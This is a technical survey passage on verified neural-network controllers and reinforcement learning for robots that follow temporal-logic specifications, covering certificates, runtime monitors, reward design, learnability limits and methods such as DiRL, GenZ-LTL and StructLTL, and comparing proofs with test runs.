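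A robot that switches controllers on arrival must recognise its region correctly. If its sensor is accurate until step 3 but then reads 0.05 too high, the robot will register that it has reached A when it is really at 2.98, and then jump over A. It should therefore switch only when the reading is inside A by at least the maximum sensor error. It also needs a time limit, because a headwind of 0.6 would hold it near 2.8, where it would otherwise wait forever. The next controller must work from every state where a run might arrive, at any step, so the designer has to verify a larger entry set.

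The robot can also combine the two rules by following the fixed schedule and comparing its measured state at each step with the set the search already computed for that step. In the oil experiment, the path left these sets before the collision, and an alarm at that point might have stopped the robot in time. But some of the 11 successful runs also left the sets, so the alarm would need some tolerance to avoid stopping them.

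### Keeping part of a guarantee after a change

Sometimes the designer learns after verification that the dynamics have changed in one place, for example because someone spilled water on the floor. For plans based on reachable sets, the proof remains valid if neither the sets nor the paths between them touch the affected area. Certificates such as those in CLAPS cover the whole state space, so it is less obvious which parts of the proof remain valid.

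Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, give a simple rule. Let ρ be the certified success probability and m the lowest value of the certificate V anywhere in the affected area. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a success probability of

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

whatever the new dynamics in that area are. The rule treats entering the area as a failure, so m replaces λ, the minimum that V must have in unsafe states, in the earlier bound of 1 − 1/λ. They prove that the same certificate cannot give a better bound without more information, since the robot might get stuck in the area forever.

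The certificate for the slipping line robot guaranteed 80%. If oil now covers [6, 7], the lowest value of V there is V(6) = 2.5, so the certificate still guarantees 60%. If the oil instead covers [1.5, 1.8], on the robot's side of A, V falls to 0.55 there and no guarantee remains.

Lutz and colleagues tested VeRecycle on the nine-room benchmark from the CLAPS paper, with new networks and certificates. In their main example, the planned route passes through room 2, where the dynamics become unknown. VeRecycle recalculates the bound for every leg without retraining, and a shortest-path program finds the route whose bounds have the highest product. The new route avoids room 2 and has an overall bound of about 34%.

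They repeated this for each of the seven rooms between start and goal. The average bound for the whole mission was 38% with VeRecycle, 42% with retraining from the old certificates, and 20% with training new certificates from scratch. Training from scratch took about 15 minutes per leg on average, and VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster. VeRecycle did worst when the affected room was next to the goal, averaging 24% compared with 40% for retraining from the old certificates. The certificates for both legs into the goal had needlessly low values in the neighbouring rooms.

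VeRecycle requires the designer to know where the dynamics have changed. It could handle oil on one patch of floor, but oil on a wheel travels with the robot and changes the dynamics everywhere. That includes the start, where V is at most 1, so the rule leaves no guarantee.

### Checking a certificate while the robot runs

A robot visits only a tiny part of its state space, so verifying a certificate everywhere mostly means checking states the robot never reaches. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate during operation, for the states just ahead of the robot. Their example is a barrier function B, a network that is non-negative at the start and negative in unsafe states. If B can never fall below zero along a run, the system stays safe.

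At each observation, a monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. This computation requires the equations of motion and the limits on the control input, but not the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the boundary where B = 0 and checks that the system cannot cross it. A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so this check involves only a few linear inequalities for each piece the region touches. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over.

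This guarantee depends on timing. Suppose observations are ε seconds apart and the backup needs h seconds to bring the system to safety. Each check starts at one observation and finishes before the next, so the following check finishes at most 2ε seconds after the first one starts. The first result must remain valid until then and still leave h seconds for the backup, so the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead. The prediction covers every instant in that period, including those between observations.

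Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to prove a barrier network with two layers of 8 neurons correct, and produced no result within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, even with a 20-second lookahead. For a network with 16 layers, which the conventional verifier had shown to be incorrect, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second one.

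The timing condition requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds, so an average of 16 milliseconds is not enough to establish it. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe region, where the monitor must examine many pieces and there is the least time to spare. The method also needs a backup that works from wherever the alarm occurs. Since the monitor predicts with a model, it would have protected the TurtleBot from the oily wheel only if that model had accounted for slipping.

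## How reinforcement learning handles the same specifications

Reinforcement learning can start from the same formula and automaton, but it finds a controller, called a policy, by trial and error and does not prove that the policy works. Researchers model the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state for every state and action. The learner isn't given these probabilities. It can only reset a simulator, or the robot itself, and run it one step at a time.

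Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the approach that most papers take:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Combine the automaton with the MDP.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions of the combined system.
4. Run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on it.

### Pairs of states and their rewards

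Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs a system state with an automaton state. A policy needs both parts. For example, the line robot at position 6 should turn back if it has not yet visited A and go on to B if it has, so a policy that receives only the position can't choose correctly in both cases.

After each simulated step, the program reads the label of the new position and updates the automaton state, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities or a product built in advance.

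The designer then chooses the rewards. Here are two simple schemes for the line robot, both of which end the run when the automaton accepts or enters the trap:

| Transition | Rewarding acceptance | Rewarding progress |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ → q₀ (waiting) | 0 | 0 |
| q₀ → q₁ (reaches A) | 0 | 0.5 |
| q₀ → trap (enters B too early) | 0 | 0 |
| q₁ → q₁ (waiting) | 0 | 0 |
| q₁ → accept (reaches B) | 1 | 0.5 |

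Under the first scheme, the average total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula, which is what the designer wants to maximise. But the reward is sparse, so an untrained policy almost never receives it. If random behaviour completes each leg of a mission once in 100 tries, a two-leg mission succeeds once in 10,000 runs and a five-leg mission once in 10 billion. Until the first success, every run receives zero reward and the learner has no basis for improving the policy.

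Rewarding progress gives earlier feedback but can change which policy is best. Suppose the task is to reach A and then B, with a reward of 0.5 for reaching each. One policy always reaches A but then has only a 50% chance of reaching B. A more careful policy reaches A 60% of the time and then always reaches B. The careful policy satisfies the formula more often (60% against 50%) but earns a lower average reward (0.6 against 0.75).

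Another remedy is to reward the robot for being close to its target. Jothimurugan and colleagues give each region a numerical value that is positive inside it and falls with distance. For A, this could be 1 − |x − 4|, which is −3 at position 0, −1 at 2 and 0.5 at 3.5. They take the minimum of the values for "and" and the maximum for "or". A second term penalises the robot for being in a forbidden region and is zero elsewhere. The learner gets feedback at every step, but this feedback can favour the wrong moves when a wall stands between the robot and its target.

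### How discounting can favour the wrong policy

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward received at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total reward finite on an endless run but also makes a slow success worth less than a fast one.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The direct route takes one step and works 90% of the time; otherwise the robot is stuck permanently. The other route takes one step to a gate, which has a 1% chance of opening at each later step and lets the robot through to the goal in the same step. This second route always succeeds eventually. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.89 for the direct route and only 0.49 for the gate. A learner that maximizes this quantity therefore takes the direct route, even though it fails 10% of the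 time.

Raising γ to 0.999 corrects the ranking, with values of 0.90 and 0.91. But if the gate opens only 0.1% of the time, the value of using it drops to 0.50 and the ranking is wrong again. Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general fix, even when the task is only to reach a region. They construct an MDP in which, for any choice of rewards and discount factor, some transition probabilities give the wrong policy a higher value. This remains true if the reward can depend on the robot's whole history, and the same argument works for safety tasks.

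The designer can instead maximise the long-run average reward. If the robot earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal, the average is 1 for every run that succeeds, however long it takes, and 0 for every other run. The expected average therefore equals the probability of success.

Averaging also fails for endless tasks. Suppose a robot has to visit b infinitely often and receives a reward of 1 per visit. One policy has a 90% chance of entering a loop where it is in b at every step, and otherwise never visits b. Another is certain to visit b once every 100 steps. The first averages 0.9 per step and the second 0.01, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine, an automaton that outputs a reward on each transition, avoids this problem in every environment. Their result covers machines that read only labels and do not depend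 on the particular MDP.

### Automata for endless tasks

For a patrol, a Büchi automaton replaces the DFA. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state example for visiting two offices repeatedly. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ to q₂ and back to q₀ as the robot makes its visits, and it accepts if it returns to q₀ infinitely often. A policy on pairs of states can use this automaton just as it would a DFA.

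Some tasks need an automaton with choices. The formula ◇□A requires the robot to eventually enter A and stay there forever, and no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. One solution is an automaton with a jump that commits the robot to staying in A from then on. After the jump, any step outside A leads to a trap. The policy treats the jump as an extra action that changes only the automaton state, and can delay it until the robot is safely inside A.

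Some automata with choices are unsuitable because the product can understate the best probability of success. For example, an automaton might have to guess at the first step whether the next label will contain A, and accept if the guess is right. One of the two guesses is always right, so the automaton accepts every run. But if a coin toss decides the next label, no policy can guess correctly more than half the time, so the product gives a success probability of 50% for a task that cannot fail. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that the best probability in the product always equals the true one. All deterministic automata have this property, and so do some automata with jumps.

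With such an automaton, an endless task becomes a reachability task. An end component is a part of the product where a policy can stay forever and keep visiting every pair in it. If an end component contains an accepting pair, the policy only has to reach that component, because from there it can satisfy the formula with probability one. De Giacomo and colleagues compute these components from a known MDP. A learner doesn't know which transitions are possible, so it can't identify them with certainty.

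### The limit on what a learner can guarantee

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a standard definition from learning theory, "probably approximately correct", to specify what a learner must guarantee from finitely many samples. For every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible one. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

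They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed horizon H such that the first H labels always settle whether it is true or false. "A holds now and at the next step" is finitary with H = 2. A co-safe formula usually isn't, because no finite number of labels may be enough to establish that it has failed. While the line robot has not reached B, for example, it might still do so later. So ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) and almost every other task in this literature are not learnable in this sense.

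The theorem applies to MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The learner is given the labels but not the transition probabilities, and one algorithm has to work for every such MDP. The negative half holds even if the learner can sample a step from any state without first reaching it.

The proof comes down to two environments that look alike. Imagine a robot in front of a door with two buttons. In the first building, button 1 opens the door to the goal and button 2 locks it forever. In the second building, the buttons are the other way round. Each press takes effect only with probability p; otherwise nothing happens. The best policy keeps pressing the right button and always succeeds, but until some press has an effect, the robot can do no better than guess which building it is in. Yang and colleagues show that the number of samples N must satisfy

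N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this gives at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues tested published algorithms on this example with p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

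A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must reach the goal within 100 steps, even the best policy succeeds with probability at most 100p. When p is below 0.001, that probability is less than 0.1, so every policy is within ε = 0.1 of the best one. The learner therefore only has to handle values of p of at least 0.001, and a fixed number of samples is enough for those. Adding "within 100 steps" to the line robot's formula makes it finitary and so learnable in principle. However, the theorem's bound depends on the number of states, so it isn't usable for a robot with a continuous state.

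Yang and colleagues also list ways to keep the formula unchanged:

- The designer may know a lower limit on the transition probabilities, which rules out the hardest environments.
- The algorithm may report whatever ε it has achieved within its time budget, although in the worst case this is 1, which says nothing.
- The designer may weaken the meaning of the formula, for example by discounting. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such versions are learnable, but the best policy for them may be the wrong one for the original task.

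Learning can still work in practice despite the theorem. Most environments are easier to learn in than the two buildings, and a policy may work very well without a guarantee on how many samples training needs.

### DiRL: one policy for each edge

Sparse rewards are less of a problem if each policy has to learn only one leg. DiRL, by Jothimurugan and colleagues, is the closest relative of the depth-first verified search. It starts from the SpectRL task graph, trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs, and looks for the route most likely to succeed. If P is an edge's success rate, measured by simulation, the edge's cost is

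c = −log P

Adding these costs along a route is the same as multiplying the success rates, so the cheapest route has the highest product. Dijkstra's algorithm finds cheapest routes by always continuing from the nearest vertex that it has not yet processed. DiRL combines it with training:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the lowest total cost from the start.
2. If it is a final vertex, return the policies along the route to it.
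3. Otherwise, run the policies along that route and collect the states in which the robot arrives.
4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge, starting from those states, and measure its success rate.
5. Mark the vertex as processed and return to step 1.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through room 1 or room 2, with these success rates:

| Route | Success rates of the two legs | Costs | Total cost | Product |
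|---|---|---|---|---|
| through room 1 | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.0513 + 0.3567 | 0.408 | 66.5% |
| through room 2 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.1625 + 0.1625 | 0.325 | 72.3% |

DiRL first trains policies for both legs out of the start. Room 1 is nearer, at a distance of 0.0513, so DiRL next trains the leg from there to the goal, which gives a total distance of 0.408. Room 2 is nearer than that, at 0.1625, so DiRL also trains the leg from room 2 to the goal and finds the shorter route. A robot that took the most reliable first step would have gone through room 1. If the second leg from room 1 had succeeded 95% of the time, the goal would have been at 0.103, nearer than room 2, and DiRL would have stopped without training the fourth network.

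Training from the states where the robot actually arrives matters because a policy may do badly from states unlike its training data. The line robot's controller for A brings it to [3, 3.25], so DiRL would train the policy for B from that interval rather than from all of A. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state seen before. Without one, the program has to replay the earlier legs each time.

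The weight of an edge therefore depends on how the robot reached the start of that edge, so the usual proof that Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path no longer applies. Suppose one route reaches a depot 95% of the time but leaves the robot facing a wall, from where the next leg succeeds 60% of the time. Another reaches the depot only 90% of the time but leaves the robot in a good position, from where the next leg succeeds 90% of the time. The second route is better because it succeeds overall 81% of the time, against 57% for the first. DiRL keeps the first because it reaches the depot more often, and trains the next leg only from where that route ends. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the search as a heuristic for this reason. They also note that DiRL follows one route from each region, although the best next move may differ between two states in the same region.

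A route of total cost c provably satisfies the specification with probability at least e⁻ᶜ. For the route through room 2, this bound is e^(−0.325), or 72.3%. It is a lower bound because a run that misses the planned route may still satisfy the task another way. The bound holds for the true success rates, but DiRL has only estimates from simulated runs.

#### Rooms and a robot arm

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on a point robot that moves through 9 or 16 connected rooms, choosing a speed and a direction at every step. Each policy was a network with two layers of 30 neurons. They compared it with five methods:

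- an earlier SpectRL algorithm, which trains one policy with shaped rewards
- QRM and HRM, which learn from reward machines
- a method based on TLTL, a variant of LTL, which turns the formula into a numerical reward but keeps no record of progress
- R-AVI, which also plans over regions but retrains every edge several times

One task in the nine-room environment required the robot to reach either the top-left or the bottom-right corner and then the top-right one. Walls block the direct path from the bottom right to the top right, so the robot has to plan ahead. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned this task. In a second version, an obstacle also made the top-left corner more difficult to reach, so the better route started with the harder leg. Only DiRL learned that version. For each edge, it used 3,000 to 30,000 training episodes of 20 steps, or at most 600,000 steps.

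The tasks in the 16-room map ranged from a single choice between two rooms to a chain of four segments, each with its own choice of route. None of the five other methods got beyond one segment. DiRL reached high success rates on all five tasks, including on a version of the map with many doors blocked. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

The robot arm is a better test of whether the method extends to realistic control, since its state has 25 dimensions and its input has four. The basic task was to move the gripper to a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target, which gives four consecutive edges. The hardest task added a choice between two pairs of targets, and the arm had to reach both targets in the chosen pair in order. Using networks with two layers of 256 neurons and at most 4,000 episodes of 40 steps per edge, DiRL learned all three arm tasks, though the hardest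 took longer, while the other methods were ineffective.

These comparisons give DiRL some advantage because it can restart the simulator from states in the middle of a task. But Jothimurugan and colleagues gave the other methods longer episodes because those methods had to learn the whole task at once, and they wrote continuous rewards by hand for QRM and HRM. They also gave R-AVI DiRL's own task graph. The gap on long tasks is therefore more likely to come from combining planning with the division into legs than from better rewards.

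### One policy for new formulas

DiRL has to train again for every task with edges it has not been trained on, whereas a policy that takes the task as an input can carry out formulas that were not used in training.

*One Subgoal at a Time*, by Guo and coauthors, introduces GenZ-LTL, which translates the new formula into a Büchi automaton and uses depth-first search to find paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state. The next transition on each path gives a reach-avoid task, or subgoal. GenZ-LTL estimates how well the policy would do on each subgoal, picks the one with the best estimate, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. If the robot takes much longer on a subgoal than it ever needed in training, GenZ-LTL switches to another, since the first may be impossible on this map.

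Two features explain most of its performance. First, it gives avoidance priority over the reward by treating it as a constraint. One network estimates the worst violation still to come, and wherever a safe option exists, training pushes the policy to keep that estimate at or below zero. Second, it simplifies the policy's input. If the robot has one distance sensor for each colour of zone, the policy receives only two sets of distances: one to the zone it should reach, and one giving the smallest distance in each direction to any zone it should avoid. The input therefore has the same form whether the task has two colours or ten, which avoids the exponential encoding of labels.

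Guo and coauthors used two environments: a 7-by-7 grid with letters in random cells, and a simulated robot that drives among randomly placed coloured zones. They compared GenZ-LTL with several other policies for new formulas. DeepLTL receives whole sequences of subgoals, RAD-embeddings receives a learned summary of an automaton, and LTL2Action receives the remaining formula, which it updates by progression. The table gives the average success and violation rates over four formulas per row:

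| Formulas | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, simpler | 98% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 4% | 62% / 7% |
| Letters, harder | 95% / 0% | 76% / 1% | 82% / 7% | 24% / 20% |
| Zones, simpler | 99% / 1% | 91% / 4% | 94% / 4% | 57% / 17% |
| Zones, harder | 98% / 1% | 87% / 3% | 70% / 0% | 12% / 17% |

The remaining runs neither satisfied nor violated the formula in the time allowed. Each formula had 500 runs, 100 for each of five trained policies. For formulas with no violations in 500 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

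On endless tasks among the zones, with runs ten times as long as in training, GenZ-LTL violated the formula in 3% to 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 13% to 39%. GenZ-LTL's rate is probably higher here partly because the runs are longer, so a small risk at each subgoal adds up.

Handling one subgoal at a time can fail because the best way to reach the first target may make the second impossible to reach. For example, a robot might fetch something from a room whose door locks behind it. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with StructLTL, whose policy takes as input the whole sequence of subgoals on its path. An attention mechanism weighs the later subgoals by their relevance to the current one, so that they influence what the robot does now, with the nearest subgoals counting most.

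StructLTL also describes each subgoal with a formula instead of a list of labels. If a transition fires on the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the program replaces them with the equivalent formula a ∧ ¬c, and the network builds its input from the parts of that formula. A policy that has learned a and b separately can then often handle a ∧ b. In training, the policy receives +1 for completing a random sequence and −1 for triggering something it should avoid. The practical version forbids only labels that lead to a dead end or undo earlier progress. Unlike the reach-avoid tasks of Wang and colleagues, it can let a robot pass through one target on its way to another.

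To test planning ahead, Jackermeier and colleagues changed the coloured-zone environment so that all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. They also built a warehouse where the robot carries crates and vases between regions, so several facts can be true at once. The ranges below cover the success rates on the individual tasks, each averaged over ten trained policies with 512 runs apiece:

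| Tasks | StructLTL | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, five ordinary tasks | 93–99% | 92–100% | 85–96% |
| Zones, three tasks that need planning ahead | 92–94% | 49–65% | 78–89% |
| Warehouse, ten tasks | 80–99% | 6–99% | 52–99% |
| Warehouse, six tasks with longer combinations than in training | 77–97% | 45–77% | 4–78% |

The second row shows the weakness of GenZ-LTL most clearly, because it performs as well as StructLTL on the ordinary tasks in the same environment. The warehouse figures are a less fair comparison, because GenZ-LTL's simplified sensor input does not work there and Jackermeier and colleagues had to use a version without it. Where the simplification does work, GenZ-LTL finishes faster than StructLTL. On the first zone task, it took 179 steps on average, compared with 222 for StructLTL. Even in the warehouse, it did clearly better than StructLTL on one task,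 with 93% compared with 80%.

StructLTL generally had lower violation rates than the other methods. It also handled chains of up to 12 subgoals after training on sequences of at most two, although its success rate fell as the chains got longer. On one consumer graphics card, training ten policies took only about half an hour in total for the zones and about three hours for the warehouse.

All of these methods assume that the robot always has access to its true label, and a policy for new formulas can only combine region names that appeared in training. Jackermeier and colleagues point to *PlatoLTL*, from January 2026, as work on the second restriction. It extends this kind of training to predicates with parameters, so a new task can also introduce new symbols.

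## Comparing verified search with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and the verified search of Wang and colleagues can start from the same formula and automaton, but the designer learns different things from each. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a policy and then measuring its success rate in test runs, as the GenZ-LTL and StructLTL papers do.

| | Verified search | Reinforcement learning with test runs |
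|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | the equations, or a simulator plus a Lipschitz constant; also a bound on any disturbance | a simulator, or the robot itself |
| Starts covered | every start in a given set | an average over the starts in the tests |
| Assurance | a proof about the model, in the sampled version with a small chance of error | a measured success rate with a margin of error |
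| Data and computing | 4,800 training starts per controller, then 66 seconds to check a plan with two legs | up to 600,000 simulated steps to train one DiRL policy |
| Size of system | three or six state variables | 25 for DiRL's robot arm |
| Formulas | co-safe; at most three transitions so far | any LTL formula in principle; StructLTL managed chains of 12 subgoals |
| Endless tasks | none | yes, but tests cover only finite runs |
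| After a failure | the transition and step where the check failed, but not always whether the robot would fail | a run that really fails, but not the other failing starts |

The check took 66 seconds and covered 33 sets with 600,000 samples each, a total of 19.8 million simulated steps. That is 33 times as many steps as DiRL needed to train a policy for one edge. A fast simulator can handle either number, but on a physical robot that takes one step per second, training that policy would take about a week and the check about 229 days.

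### Where the two overlap

Reinforcement learning can produce the controllers that the search then checks. Wang and colleagues make no assumption about how the networks were trained and name reinforcement learning as one option, although their own networks imitate a solver. The controllers for the racing car and those of CLAPS were trained with reinforcement learning and then formally verified. So the designer must often decide whether to stop after the test runs or go on to a proof.

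A designer could also train one policy for the whole formula and verify it afterwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual method, which follows the policy through pairs of system and automaton states. The combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, and the survey calls this kind of formal verification intractable for long horizons or many state variables.

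Most of the tools in their survey therefore check one decision at a time. For example, a tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to drive forward, for any sensor noise within some bound. Such a proof needs no model of the surroundings but, like any check of the network alone, it doesn't rule out a later collision. The reach-avoid tasks from the automaton are a compromise, since each check covers many steps but only one leg of the mission.

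### Experiments that come close to a comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of verified search with reinforcement learning. Neither paper by Wang and coauthors includes a reinforcement-learning baseline, and the appendices of the 2023 paper add only the controllers' accuracy, more experimental detail and one further mission. A fair comparison would also be hard to set up because, according to Marzari and colleagues, there are no standard benchmarks for verifying a policy's behaviour over many steps.

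The closest comparison is in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, where Sun and Shoukry tested their planner against PEARL, an algorithm that trains on several tasks to adapt quickly to a new one. Both methods trained on four maps in which two obstacles stood at different heights. The tests used one of these maps and three new ones that required a different way around the obstacles. On the training map, PEARL produced a safe path after two trial runs. On the new maps, its paths were still unsafe after 100 trial runs each, while the planner reached the goal safely every time.

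This result favours the planner for reasons that have little to do with proofs. The planner received each new map, whereas PEARL had to infer the task from its trial runs. Sun and Shoukry also chose the kind of map that earlier work had shown to be hard for algorithms like PEARL, and they report individual paths instead of success rates. Their planner also trains its networks by reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two ways of using reinforcement learning.

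Kresse and colleagues provide a second approximate comparison, using a task in which a car must not hit the vehicle ahead. They gave ReachECO and a reinforcement-learning method called STLGym the same information about which states are unsafe. STLGym trained its controllers for another 200,000 steps with a reward based on a temporal-logic formula. None of these controllers was safe in every test, and some earned much less reward than before. ReachECO repaired and verified all five of its controllers, taking an average of 19 seconds each. However, the two methods used different types of network, and the task has only two state variables and one safety requirement.

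### The same 98.69%, proved and tested

For the simulated ground robot, Wang and colleagues report a probability of at least 0.9869, which is their confidence that all 33 computed sets are large enough. A designer can also get this figure by testing, but it would not measure this confidence.

Suppose the designer picks starting states and disturbances at random from a chosen distribution and makes n independent runs. If the true success rate were 0.9869 or lower, the probability that all n runs succeed would be at most 0.9869ⁿ. For n = 228 this is

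0.9869²²⁸ ≈ 0.0495

So 228 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the success rate is above 98.69%.

| | Verified | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | every run from every start in the set succeeds | more than 98.69% of runs succeed, for the chosen distribution |
| Confidence in the claim | 98.69% | 95% |
| Simulated steps | 19.8 million | 7,524 |

Raising the confidence of the test to 98.69% takes 329 clean runs, but even then the claim allows 1.31% of runs to fail.

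The ground robot starts in a square with sides of 0.1. Suppose its controller fails from one corner of that square, 0.007 by 0.007, which is about 0.5% of the area. With uniformly random starts, 228 test runs would miss the corner about a third of the time. The tested claim would still be true, because the success rate is 99.5%. But if a charging dock always left the robot in that corner, the robot would fail on every mission. If its assumptions hold, the formal check would wrongly accept this controller with probability at most about 1.3%.

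On the other hand, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables. It is still 228 for a robot arm with 25 state variables, whereas the number of samples that ε-RandUP needs grows exponentially with the dimension. The designer can also do the runs on the real robot, so that they include any slipping and sensor errors that occur during them.

The runs have to be made after training has ended, and the designer has to fix their number in advance. Allowing one failure requires 361 runs for the same claim. A designer who retrains after every failure and stops at the first clean batch has weaker evidence than the 95% figure implies, because a poor controller may eventually pass a batch by luck.

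### What each side can argue

The best argument for proofs is that they cover every mission, while tests often miss rare failures. A controller that succeeds in 99.9% of runs will probably pass a test of 228 runs, but it can be expected to fail about a thousand times if a fleet uses it for a million missions.

Verification covers only the model's behavior, which can differ from the robot's. A TurtleBot with oil on its wheel hit an obstacle although its plan had passed every check. Proofs also exist only for small systems, and a designer might simplify a model until the proof works, making the model less like the robot.

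This reply is strong, but it also applies to simulated tests, which depend on a model too. Unlike a success rate from a simulator, a proof comes with an explicit bound on the disturbance it tolerates. The designer can measure whether the real robot stays within that bound, and the robot can keep checking while it runs.

The best argument for reinforcement learning is that it works on systems that no verifier can handle. Manganaris and colleagues recall the "bitter lesson" that methods that make good use of more data and computing tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. If the only verifiable controller is a small network that performs badly, a larger one with a good test record may be safer.

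Manganaris and colleagues, however, point out that learned policies often do badly in situations unlike their training. Tests run in the simulator that produced the training data are unlikely to include such situations, so a long record of success may be weak evidence that a policy will work in a new building or with a worn motor. The argument for testing is therefore much stronger when the tests are run under the conditions of use.

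### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a value function, which gives a policy's expected discounted reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under suitable rewards and some conditions on the policy, this function also gives a certificate that the policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability one.

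The simplest case is an automaton that accepts if the run visits a target set T infinitely often. The states here are pairs of a system state and an automaton state. The reward is 1 at every step in T and 0 elsewhere, so V can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The certificate is the gap

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

Outside T the immediate reward is 0, so V(s) equals γ times the expected next value. The expected next value is therefore V(s)/γ, which is larger than V(s) whenever V(s) is positive. So until the run reaches T, V rises on average and W falls. If W falls by at least a fixed amount per step, the run reaches T with probability one, for the same reason as with the CLAPS certificate. The same argument applies again after every visit to T.

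For the line robot, T can be the accepting state, which the automaton never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the run from 0 gives these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| V | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10 |
| W | 4.10 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

If a policy could send the robot into the trap, V would be 0 there and W would stay at 10. The conditions must hold for every state in a set that contains the start and that the robot never leaves. That set would include the trap, so the check would fail. Someone has to supply the set, which is itself hard to find.

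Other formulas need conditions of the form "if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". Abate and colleagues give two reward designs for these. The first pays a reward in B and wherever the policy will never visit A or B again, so the designer has to know where that is. The second needs only the formula. It pays a reward in B, charges a penalty in A outside B, and discounts only at those states. The ratio of reward to penalty must be at least

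(1/(1 − γ)) · (1/γᴴ⁺¹ − 1)

where H bounds the expected number of steps in A before the run reaches B. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is 8.4 for H = 7 but 176 for H = 100, so slow tasks need very uneven rewards.

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. They used eight formulas, some of which describe endless tasks, and for each one they tested a policy that always succeeds and one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for all the successful policies and for none of the others, and the model checker PRISM confirmed the result. One of the rejected policies succeeds 83% of the time, but this kind of certificate can only show that a policy always succeeds, so it gives no bound on that probability.

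These tests involved no learning, because Abate and colleagues computed V exactly from linear equations, and PRISM can already answer the question for a maze of this size. The method would be more useful for continuous systems, where V would be a neural network with errors. When the robot is 200 steps from acceptance and γ is 0.99, W lies between 0 and 100 but falls by only 0.14 per step. Errors of 0.07 in opposite directions at two successive states can cancel that decrease. A bad estimate can't produce a false guarantee, since the conditions are sufficient for any function that meets them. But a program still has to prove that the function meets them at every state, and this step limits CLAPS to a few state variables.

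### Repairing a controller after a failed check

Failures can also guide the repair of a controller. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that map all the states in which a policy chooses a forbidden action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to compute this map. A probabilistic method found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. These maps cover single decisions, so they can miss the earlier choice that made a collision unavoidable.

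ReachECO, the repair procedure of Kresse and colleagues, searches for that earlier choice. Suppose its forward analysis finds a box of states at step 12 from which the controller's action might lead to a collision:

1. ReachECO looks for another action that is safe from that box for one step.
2. If there is none, it goes back to the boxes at step 11 that led there and looks for an action that allows two safe steps. From every box that this action can lead to, there must again be a safe action.
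3. It keeps going back, adding one step to the requirement each time. If it gets to the start without success, it returns "unknown".
4. Several failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, and prefers actions close to the original ones.
5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the change affects, since the robot may now go somewhere new.

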